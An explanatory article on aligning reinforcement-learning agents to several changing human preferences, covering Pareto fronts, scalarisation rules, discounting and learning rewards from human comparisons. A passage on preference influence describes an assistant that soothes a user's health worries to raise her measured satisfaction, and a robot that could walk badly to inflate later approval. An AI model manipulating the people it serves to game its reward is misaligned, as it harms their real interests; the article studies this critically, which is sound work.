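# Aligning reinforcement-learning agents to several, changing human preferences

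## Agents, preference dimensions and three kinds of change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. People usually judge behaviour by several criteria, although most of the theory assumes that one score is enough. Someone watching a robot cross a room may care about its speed, its battery use and whether its gait looks human, and may weigh these differently next week.

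Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) identify two difficulties with human preferences in *AlignDiff*. Preferences are abstract, meaning they are hard to write down as a formula, and mutable, meaning they differ between people and change over time within one person. Methods for aligning agents with several changing preferences mostly address one problem or the other. Abstractness is better defined than mutability, which covers several situations that differ more than the term suggests.

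A preference dimension is one respect in which people judge an agent's behaviour. Papers also use the terms "objective" and "attribute". For a simulated two-legged walking robot, a standard test body in this research, Dong and colleagues use speed, torso height, stride length, which leg it favours, and "humanness". For most purposes, speed, energy use and how human the gait looks are enough.

### The robot as a decision process

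The state is the simulator's description of the robot at a given instant: the angles of its joints, how fast they are turning, and the height and tilt of the torso. The agent chooses an action, here a set of torques at the joints, and the simulated physics produces the next state. The policy, usually written π, is the rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Researchers model this setup as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

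After each step the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The sum of these rewards over time is the return, and later rewards normally count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation is needed because both the policy and the physics involve chance. With a very low γ, a walking robot rewarded for speed may do best by lunging forward at once, since the fall that follows barely reduces its return.

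If there is only one reward, an engineer has to combine speed, energy and gait into a single formula before training starts. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual routine, in which the engineer guesses a formula, trains the agent, watches the result, adjusts the penalties and trains again. They object that this leaves the engineer to decide trade-offs that someone else should decide. They also point out that doubling the reward for one quality need not double that quality, so the effects of a formula are hard to predict. Finally, the routine stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one available. They give the example of two studies on controlling a clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. One study used a single hand-built reward and got acceptable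 results. A later one tried several ways of combining the goals and found policies that beat the first study's.

### Keeping the scores apart

The alternative is to leave the scores uncombined. In a multi-objective Markov decision process the states, actions and physics stay as they were, but each step now yields a reward vector, a list with one number per preference dimension. Some entries are easy to supply. Forward velocity will serve for speed, and a penalty that grows with the torques will serve for energy. The return becomes a list too. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, a method for training sets of policies with different trade-offs, define the return on dimension *i* as

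$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t),$$

which is the ordinary discounted sum, taken once for each dimension.

Two lists of numbers often cannot be ranked the way two single numbers always can, and most of what is distinctive about the field follows from this. The table gives invented expected returns for four walking policies, where higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Speed | Energy economy | Human likeness | Dominated? |
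|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 9 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Stroll | 5 | 6 | 8 | No |
| Shuffle | 4 | 5 | 3 | Yes, by Stroll |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 1 | No |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. Stroll beats Shuffle in all three columns, so nobody who cares only about these three dimensions has a reason to pick Shuffle. Neither Sprint nor Stroll dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates, and here it contains three. Real fronts can be much larger. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on six dimensions and plotted a front of 30,720 policies.

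A behaviour can be on the front without being useful. Standing still is on the front in the invented example, and something similar happens in simulation. Janwani and colleagues note that a simulated one-legged hopper gets its best energy score by not moving at all. The dimensions also don't always conflict. Their humanoid walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms than when it held them rigid, although arm swinging and arm rigidness were separate entries in the reward vector. Engineers often find out which dimensions really conflict only after training.

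To choose among the policies on the front, somebody has to state what matters. The most common way is to give a weight vector, which has one non-negative number for each dimension and sums to one. The simplest way to use it (there are others, with different consequences) is to multiply each return by its weight and add the results. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for each of the others, Sprint scores 6.6 and Stroll 5.8. If human likeness gets the 0.6 instead, Stroll scores 7.0 and Sprint 4.6. Shuffle scores lower than Stroll whatever the weights.

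Many papers call the weight vector "the preference", which is confusing because the vector only roughly describes what a person wants. Dong and colleagues instead use a target strength, which is the requested level of a dimension, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. With a target strength of 0.5 for speed, a person asks for a medium pace. A weight of 0.5 on speed instead sets how much of the other qualities to give up for more speed, so the resulting robot may well sprint.

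### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Human likeness has no obvious formula. Janwani and colleagues list among their method's limits that it needs every dimension defined in advance, even though qualities such as naturalness are hard to express mathematically. The usual workaround is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples and a reward is fitted to their answers.

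Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a version in which three processes run side by side. The agent practises, using its current estimate of the reward. People watch pairs of clips from that practice, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better of the two, or call it a tie. A neural network then adjusts the estimated reward so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the estimated rewards summed over clips 1 and 2, then

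$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose clip 1 totals 2 and clip 2 totals 1. The model then gives clip 1 a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73 because only the difference matters, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired or careless viewer makes mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

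The method needs little human time. Experiments with human raters on standard tasks each took between 30 minutes and five hours of that time, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula.

It produces only one reward, however. Suppose two viewers compare a fast, mechanical walk with a slow, lifelike one, and one always picks the fast walk while the other always picks the lifelike one. Their pooled answers split evenly, so the reward that fits them best gives the two clips the same total, even though neither viewer is indifferent. That reward does not show what they disagreed about. A single viewer whose priorities change halfway through the session would produce the same kind of data. Asking separately about speed, energy and gait avoids this loss, but does not settle what to do when the answers change.

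### Three kinds of change

Hayes and colleagues distinguish changes in preferences from changes in the environment. If the floor turns icy, the physics changes and a robot must learn to walk again, even though its owner still wants the same things. Her preferences can also change while the physics stays the same. Preferences change in more than one way, and a remedy for one kind of change can be useless or harmful for another.

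The easiest case is a new request. The owner usually likes a stroll, but today she is late and asks for speed. Her tastes may be the same as yesterday, but she has asked for a different setting. The remedy is to prepare the agent for every setting in advance. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard tool, a weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weight vector as an input alongside the state. The weights can then change without retraining, even in the middle of a walk. AlignDiff handles changing preferences in a similar way, using target strengths instead of weights. Both approaches need someone to announce the change, and both assume that the scores for each dimension still mean what they meant during training.

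Preference drift, a change in what a person wants that the agent did not cause, breaks one or both of those conditions. An owner recovering from an injury may gradually come to find the old pace too slow but not think to say so. Or he may see better robots elsewhere and start to think that a gait he once called human looks stiff. No choice of weights can fix the second problem, because the learned score for human likeness is itself out of date. The agent needs a way to notice that its predictions have become less accurate, new comparisons, and a rule for how far to trust the old ones.

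There is little evidence on how much drift to expect. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for an earlier dataset two years before. In blind conversations, these people preferred language models trained on the old ratings to both a generic model and one given a description of the user in its prompt. That is some reason not to build agents that quickly discard old judgements. But a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's pooled ratings. The old ratings may have remained useful mostly because they captured tastes that many people share. In that case, the result is little evidence of how much any one person's preferences had changed.

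The hardest case is preference influence, where the agent's own actions change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than nagging her does, so the best policy by that measure is to soothe her. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. A walking robot could do something similar. If its training rewards next month's approval ratings, walking clumsily this month might be an easy way to make an ordinary gait look good later.

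When an agent influences Alice's preferences, the remedy for drift, keeping its model of her up to date, makes matters worse. The agent will record her new tastes and serve them, and if its reward comes from serving them, it has an incentive to produce tastes that are easy to serve. Influence calls for a restraint on the agent instead. For systems that choose what people see online, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating before release how a policy would shift users' preferences, and penalising shifts outside a set judged safe. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget that caps both the total change a system may induce and the change in any single step. It treats preference change as natural, and aims to limit shifts that are large or fast and that come mainly from the system.

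Experiments have found that AI can influence people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Those assigned to the AI became more willing to choose an AI again, whether or not they had wanted one. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. The chatbots in the experiments had instructions to be supportive and empathetic, which did not mention winning people over. The preference that changed was for a kind of listener, which is quite different from a preference about how to trade off speed and gait.

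The random assignment matters because, without it, the records would show only that people talked to an AI and later liked the idea more, which could also result from drift. A log of ratings shows that a preference has changed, but determining whether the agent changed it requires knowing what the person would have come to want if the agent had behaved differently. An ordinary deployed system has no record of that.

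## Choosing a rule for trading off the dimensions

An agent can follow a changed preference only if the person has some way of stating it, and the form of the statement limits which behaviours she can get. The usual form is a weight vector, but there are others. Many of them work through a scalarisation, a rule that turns a vector of returns into one number to be maximised or minimised. A strict ranking of the dimensions cannot be reduced to one number in this way. A very small example is enough to show how far the rules differ. Suppose a robot has only three walking policies, with these returns for speed and human likeness:

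$$A = (10, 0), \qquad B = (4, 4), \qquad C = (0, 10).$$

A is fast and mechanical, C is slow and lifelike, and B is mediocre in both speed and realism. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

### Linear weights

The linear rule scores a vector of returns **v** by

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

Let *w* be the weight on speed. Then A scores 10*w*, C scores 10(1 − *w*), and B scores 4 whatever the weights. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the better of A and C always scores at least 5, and no linear weights select B. If the owner wants a bit of both and asks for equal weights, she still gets either A or C. On a graph, B lies where the front dips below the straight line from A to C.

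Linear weights require the user to set an exchange rate between dimensions. Weights of 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on human likeness mean that one unit of speed is worth three units of human likeness. This rate is hard to choose when the units are arbitrary, and rescaling one dimension changes it even if the weights stay the same. De las Heras Molins and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights miss policies in dents in the Pareto front and cannot enforce a strict priority. They use them anyway because the algorithms are simple and the weights are easy to interpret.

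### Distance from an ideal point

The Chebyshev rule needs weights and also an ideal point **z**\*, normally the best return available on each dimension taken alone. It selects the policy with the smallest value of

$$D_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i^* - v_i),$$

which is the largest weighted shortfall. In the example the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and C but only 3 for B, so the rule selects B. It goes on selecting B for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The weights no longer act as an exchange rate. They state how serious it is to fall short on each dimension.

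*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy, including any in a dent, is a solution of this rule for some choice of positive weights. The rule can also return a policy that is not Pareto-optimal, because it compares policies only by their worst shortfall. If the robot had a fourth policy with returns (4, 5), that policy would dominate B but only tie with it under equal weights.

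A smooth version breaks such ties. In the form used by Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, and with the sign reversed so that smaller is again better, it is

$$D_{\mathbf{w},\mu}(\mathbf{v}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i^* - v_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

Every dimension now contributes, and the parameter μ sets how much more the worst one contributes than the others. As μ approaches zero, the rule becomes the plain Chebyshev rule, and as μ grows, its ranking of policies approaches that of linear weights. In the example, equal weights select B as long as μ is below about 6. Above that, A and C win again, so too much smoothing defeats the purpose of the rule.

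Some smoothing helps because the plain Chebyshev rule is hard to train with. At any moment only the worst dimension affects learning, and which dimension is worst can switch abruptly. Murillo-González and colleagues compared the plain rule with linear weights on a ground robot that had to find scattered objects, limit its exposure and explore the area. They measured hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a method's policies dominate. The plain Chebyshev rule scored 0.122 and linear weights 0.199, with a spread of about 0.06 on each, even though the Chebyshev rule can in theory reach more policies.

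Their own method, which adjusts μ during training, scored 0.291. It also changes the learning algorithm by estimating each dimension's return separately and removing conflicts between the updates for different dimensions. With those changes, a fixed μ of 5 did about as well (0.290), and even a μ of 0.01 reached 0.276. When they left out the conflict removal, the score fell to 0.187. Most of the improvement seems to come from the changes to the learning algorithm rather than from adjusting μ.

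The ideal point is also hard to set, because the best possible returns are unknown before training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as an input, uses a running estimate. Among the rules tested there, smooth Chebyshev was the most robust on fronts with deep dents. But if the estimate changes during training, the same weights come to represent a different trade-off.

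### Priorities, thresholds and targets

People who would rather not give weights can use a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, which needs only a ranking of the dimensions. This rule compares policies on the top dimension and uses the next one only to break a tie. It selects A if speed comes first and C if human likeness comes first, and it never selects B.

This rule makes sense when one outcome is so unsafe that no gain elsewhere could justify any increase in its probability. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive the rule for such cases in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, but concede that these cases may be uncommon. The rule is absurd for trading off speed against gait, since the tiniest gain in speed would outweigh any loss of human likeness. Estimated returns also almost never tie exactly, so the lower dimensions would hardly ever count. Shakerinava and colleagues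 mention an earlier algorithm that gives each dimension some slack.

Linear weights can partly reproduce the effect of giving one score priority over another if the scores have known bounds. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the accuracy of the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving evidence, both between 0 and 1. An answer with accuracy 1 therefore always gets a higher total than one with accuracy 0, whatever their retrieval scores. When accuracies are closer, retrieval can reverse the order. For example, an answer with accuracy 0.5 and perfect retrieval totals 0.75, which is higher than the total for accuracy 0.7 with no retrieval progress.

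With a threshold, the user names a minimum for one dimension and asks for as much as possible of another:

$$\text{maximise } J_2(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_1(\pi) \ge c,$$

where *J*ᵢ is the expected return on dimension *i*. If the owner requires a speed of at least 4 and otherwise wants human likeness, she gets B. If she raises the minimum to 5, she gets A, and human likeness drops from 4 to 0. The rule suits people who know what is good enough, but they need some idea of what is attainable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also describe a variant that counts how many thresholds a policy meets. With a minimum of 3 on both dimensions, B meets two and the others one each.

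Engineers often replace a constraint with a penalty, which amounts to linear weighting. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must get past an unsafe region. With their penalty, the best route cuts through the region because it is shorter. If safety takes priority, the robot goes around. A constraint can produce either route, depending on how much risk it permits.

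The target strengths that Dong and colleagues use in AlignDiff ask for a level of each dimension. One simple way to turn them into a rule is to scale the achieved levels *s*ᵢ to between 0 and 1 and minimise the squared misses,

$$\sum_i (s_i - t_i)^2 ,$$

where *t*ᵢ are the targets. After dividing the returns by ten, a target of (0.4, 0.4) selects B. It would still select B if a policy at (0.5, 0.5) were available, although that policy dominates B. This is sensible for stride length, where longer isn't better, and wrong for safety. A target nobody can reach causes a different problem. For (1, 1), squared misses favour B, but absolute misses favour A and C. The user has then left part of the trade-off to whoever chose the formula.

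### Averages or single episodes

Linear weights never select B, but this is a weak objection to them if only average returns matter. An agent can toss a coin before each walk and use A for heads and C for tails. Its average return is then (5, 5), which beats B on both dimensions.

The reply holds generally. Qiu and colleagues show that if policies may randomise, the set of achievable average returns is convex and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some linear weights. Linear weights therefore miss Pareto-optimal policies only when the agent has to act deterministically. But they still give poor control over which policy is selected. At equal weights, A, C and every possible coin toss between them score 5, so the weights do not single out the fair coin. At any other weights, either A or C alone scores highest. The Chebyshev rule gives better control here, because a weight of 0.7 on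 speed selects a coin that picks A 70% of the time.

This weakens the usual argument for Chebyshev rules in reinforcement learning. Murillo-González and colleagues justify their rule by noting that linear weights miss dents in the Pareto front, yet they train policies that randomise and define success by average returns. Dents may still exist in practice because policy networks cannot randomise freely. A typical network for continuous control outputs a single bell curve of torques centred on one value, so it cannot choose at random between two gaits.

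The coin toss looks much worse if each walk matters by itself. Suppose the owner judges every walk by its worse dimension. Each walk under the coin toss is either mechanical or slow, so it scores 0 every time, while B scores 4. Let **G** be the vector of returns from one episode and *u* the person's utility function, which here takes the smaller of the two numbers. The two ways of judging a policy are

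$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The utility of the average return, known as "scalarised expected returns", is 5 for the coin toss and 4 for B. The average of the individual returns' utilities, known as "expected scalarised returns", is 0 for the coin toss and 4 for B.

A utility function can be applied to the average outcome over many runs or to the outcome of each run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay. A patient goes through a treatment once, so she will experience her own outcome, not the average over many patients. The paper adds a third option, which is to apply the utility function at every time step and sum the results. This suits harms that happen in a single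 moment, such as car collisions, because many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. All three criteria agree when utility is linear, so the choice between them is easy to overlook until someone uses a nonlinear utility function.

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three. Their example is a rota for workers handling a toxic substance. A large dose in a day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years can each harm them, and standard methods optimise for only one of these.

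The choice also affects thresholds. If the owner requires a speed of at least 4 on average, a coin that picks A 40% of the time gives (4, 6) and beats B, even though 60% of those walks have a speed of 0. Anyone who sets a minimum for safety should state whether it applies to the average or to every episode.

### Is one reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They held that this reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

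Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They objected that a weighted sum limits which solutions an agent can find and cannot express a strict priority. They also argued that an agent that observes separate rewards can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, and so adapt almost at once when priorities shift. An agent that has only observed the total has no such knowledge to draw on. This argument would hold even if one number could express every goal, and it seems the stronger one for agents with changing users.

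Whether one number can express every goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate show that any single deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward. An engineer who wants such a policy can reward whatever it does, but she must already know which policy she wants. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward should rank imperfect policies correctly too.

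A single reward does badly on this stricter test. Skalse and Abate consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if one such reward ranks all policies the same way as a multi-objective rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Markov rewards therefore can't reproduce the rankings given by priority orders, worst-dimension rules, threshold counts or constraints, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

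Bowling and colleagues (2023) identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recounts, the preferences must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a further one about discounting over time. The axioms help to explain why particular rules fail:

- *Completeness* requires that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that someone may quite rationally decline to do either when speed and safety conflict.
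- *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. None of the rules above breaks it.
- *Independence* requires that swapping one option in a lottery for an equally good one makes no difference. Judge average returns by the worse dimension, and A and C tie at 0. A lottery between A and A also scores 0, but a lottery between A and C scores 5.
- *Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A strict priority on safety breaks it, because any chance of disaster makes the lottery worse than the safe middle option.

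Shakerinava and colleagues show that a strict priority order, which gives up only continuity, still allows a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constraints also violate independence, and the best policy may have to randomise or may depend on where the agent starts. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes this as evidence against the single-reward view, since a single reward always allows a deterministic optimal policy.

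These theorems assume a fixed description of the state. If the state also includes running totals of past rewards, a single reward can depend on them and express some of the goals it otherwise could not. For example, an agent that should do well on its worse dimension in each episode needs these totals to know which dimension has the lower total so far. A single reward may therefore need information that the rewards for the individual dimensions do not.

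### Dimensions with different discount rates

Even a plain weighted sum runs into this problem if the dimensions have different discount factors. These can differ for ordinary reasons, such as urgency. Vamplew and colleagues point out that pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem using an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted rewards from work and play.

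| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent is in the same state with the same rewards, so the same calculation favors playing once more and starting the day after. The agent therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

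Pitis proves that this problem extends beyond the example. No rule that bases the combined preference only on the present state can meet all five of his requirements. The combined preference must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and be indifferent whenever every separate preference is, and today's plan for tomorrow must still look best tomorrow. Each separate preference must also count for something, and the rule must work for any set of them. The first two requirements force the combination to be a weighted sum. For the plan to stay consistent, the sum must discount the future at the same rate as each of its parts, which is impossible if their rates differ. If the rates are equal, a weighted sum works.

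The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each dimension's weight by that dimension's discount factor, so it has to remember only one extra number per dimension. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Starting work now is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing again first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

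A consistent agent keeps following a person's first-day preferences even after those preferences change. Pitis objects that nobody should be stuck carrying out their ancestors' wishes, and proposes fading out old weights in favour of current ones over time. In his test, the person gradually comes to value occasional play over the first ten steps. An agent that never fades the old weights plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first-day preferences but ignores the new taste. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weights at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by the same measure. An agent that uses only current weights plays for the first five steps, which lowers the value to 2.635. Choosing how quickly to fade the old weights means judging whether the earlier or the later person's wishes should count, and Pitis's axioms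 do not settle that.

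## Learning the dimensions from human comparisons

All of these rules need a return for each preference dimension, and for human likeness that return has to come from people's answers. The question determines what an engineer can recover from those answers. Suppose a viewer watches two clips of a walking robot, and only speed and human likeness matter. The table lists four ways to ask her about the clips.

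| Question about each pair | Answers for 1,000 pairs | What the engineer needs first | What the answers can determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is faster? Which looks more human? | 2,000 | Names for the dimensions | A score for each dimension |
| Which is better if speed has weight 0.7? | 1,000 per weight vector | Names, and a viewer who can apply weights | A score for each dimension, given enough different weights |
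| Which is better? | 1,000 | Each clip's return on each dimension | The viewer's weights |
| Which is better, or are they equally good, or impossible to compare? | 1,000 | The number of dimensions | The total score and the amount of conflict |

### One question per dimension

The simplest approach fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each dimension. If δᵢ is clip 1's lead in estimated return on dimension *i*, the model and its loss are

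$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta_i}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i) \,\big],$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the viewer picks clip 1 on that dimension and 0 if she picks clip 2. This is the standard cross-entropy loss, added up over the dimensions.

Suppose clip 1 leads by 1 on speed and trails by 1 on human likeness. The model predicts that viewers will call it the faster clip 73% of the time and the more humanlike one 27% of the time. If viewers instead answer one overall question and weigh the dimensions equally, the lead and deficit cancel, and the model predicts 50%. It also predicts 50% for two identical clips and for a pair with a lead of 10 and a deficit of 10. A single overall score therefore cannot distinguish a pair with no differences from a pair with a severe conflict.

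*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2023) learns scores for attributes such as softness of movement from clips ordered by how strongly they show each attribute. A user then asks for more or less of an attribute until the behaviour suits her. Across four tasks and nine attributes, users needed to give feedback only about ten times. That count excludes the feedback used to learn the attributes, so much of the work has moved from the user to whoever ordered the clips. AlignDiff also trains its model of attribute strength on per-dimension comparisons.

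People have to make more comparisons as the number of dimensions grows, but their answers don't depend on how anyone trades one dimension off against another. The old answers therefore remain valid if the owner later decides that speed matters more.

The learned units also depend on how easy each dimension is to judge. Suppose that, for some pair, 95% of viewers agree on which clip is faster but only 73% agree on which looks more human. The fitted scores for the two clips then differ by 2.9 on speed and 1 on looking human. With equal weights, speed counts almost three times as much, although the viewers have shown only that it is easier to judge. An engineer can rescale the dimensions, but the viewers' answers do not determine the right scale.

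### A judgement under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, put the weights into the question. Each item of data consists of two clips, a weight vector **w**, and an answer saying which clip is better under those weights, with a tie allowed. The choice model is Bradley-Terry applied to the weighted return:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred} \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}}.$$

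The loss is again the cross-entropy. For the pair above, the predicted probability is 73% with a weight of 1 on speed, 62% with a weight of 0.75, and 50% with equal weights. Asking about one dimension at a time is the special case in which that dimension has all the weight.

With two dimensions, two different weight vectors are in principle enough to learn both scores, because each determines one combination of them. Further weights are mainly useful for checking whether people combine the dimensions linearly. They do not if their answers under equal weights differ from what their answers on speed and human likeness predict.

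Mu and colleagues could not run that check because their teacher was a program that computed the true weighted return of both clips and always chose the higher. In each round of feedback it judged 300 pairs under each of 10 weight vectors, giving 3,000 answers. A person who took ten seconds over each would need more than eight hours per round, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed at most five hours of human time for a whole standard task. It is also strange to ask a person to compare clips under numerical weights. Drago and colleagues object that viewers can apply such weights only if they can already put numbers on the qualities they are weighing.

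The experiments tested an agent that learned its rewards from comparisons against the same learning algorithm given the true rewards. On three small benchmarks, the agent with learned rewards matched the other in average utility, though not always in hypervolume. It did better on a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway. The program that answered the comparisons computed its answers from the true rewards, so they added no information about people's wishes, and the advantage must have come from the training process. On the motorway, the agent with the true rewards improved early, then got much worse and recovered slowly, while the agent with learned rewards had no such collapse.

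### Testing the optimality theorem

Mu and colleagues also prove that comparisons under stated weights can lead an agent to the Pareto front. Any policy the teacher ranks highest under some weights is on the front, and if the front is convex, trying all the weights finds all of it. For a non-convex front, the teacher instead judges each dimension separately, and the algorithm discards policies that lose to another policy on all of them. If a learned reward vector ranks every pair of clips exactly as the teacher does under every weight vector, maximising its weighted return gives the policy the teacher would choose.

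The last result is nearly true by definition because it requires the reward to agree perfectly with the teacher. Rewards learned in training are always slightly wrong, and the result does not bound the damage those errors can cause.

The algorithm in the first result can keep a policy that another dominates. Suppose two policies have returns (10, 0) and (10, 3), where the first number is speed. With all the weight on speed they tie, so the algorithm keeps both, although the second dominates the first. Requiring every weight to be positive fixes this. The method for non-convex fronts can also keep dominated policies, because it discards a policy only if another beats it on every dimension.

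The proofs also rest on assumptions about the teacher and the task:

- *The teacher can compare any two clips under any weights, and her answers are transitive and never change.* This rules out preference drift from the start. Mu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may fail in practice, and suggest methods for non-transitive answers as future work.
- *The best policy stays the best under all sufficiently similar weights.* This lets a finite grid of weights stand in for all of them. It fails wherever the best policy switches. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, A and C tie at equal weights, and the slightest change makes one of them worse than the other. On a smoothly curved front the best policy changes with every change in the weights. The loss from using a nearby policy is usually small, so a fine grid still gives a good approximation, but not the entire front.
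- *The clips are long enough.* A clip shows only part of a walk, and whatever happens afterwards could reverse the verdict.

Under the last assumption, the proof can rely on a clip comparison if the lead within the clip is at least as large as any difference that could arise later. For weighted rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and clips of *H* steps, the lead must be at least 200 × 0.99ᴴ. For ten-step clips, the required lead is 181, but the largest possible lead is 19. Clips must last at least 69 steps for any pair to meet the condition. The experiments used this discount factor and clips of 3 to 10 steps. In one benchmark, episodes lasted only six steps, so the clips covered whole episodes. In the others, short clips may well work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not explain why.

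The theorem ranks policies by their average return, which means ranking gambles between clips. A viewer who has only compared single clips has not said how she would rank those gambles.

### One overall judgement with hidden weights

It is much easier for the viewer to say which clip she likes better and leave her weights unstated. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that she has a fixed weight vector that the engineer does not know. The choice model is

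$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}},$$

where η says how consistent her answers are. This looks almost the same as the model with stated weights, but the known and unknown quantities have changed places. The engineer now knows δ, the difference in returns on each dimension, and fits **w** by logistic regression, with a loss of log(1 + exp(−η **w**·δ)) when she prefers clip 1.

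Although Cherukuri and Lala describe their aim as recovering a hidden reward vector, their regression takes the vector returns as given, so it can recover the direction of the weights but not the dimensions. If the returns were also unknown, overall answers would reveal only the weighted total. A clip's high total could come from speed or from human likeness, and every way of dividing it would fit the answers equally well. The method therefore suits cases where someone has already learned the dimensions and wants to know what a particular user cares about.

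The clips being compared must also differ in enough ways. If the agent uses the same amount of energy in every clip, the answers contain no information about the weight on energy.

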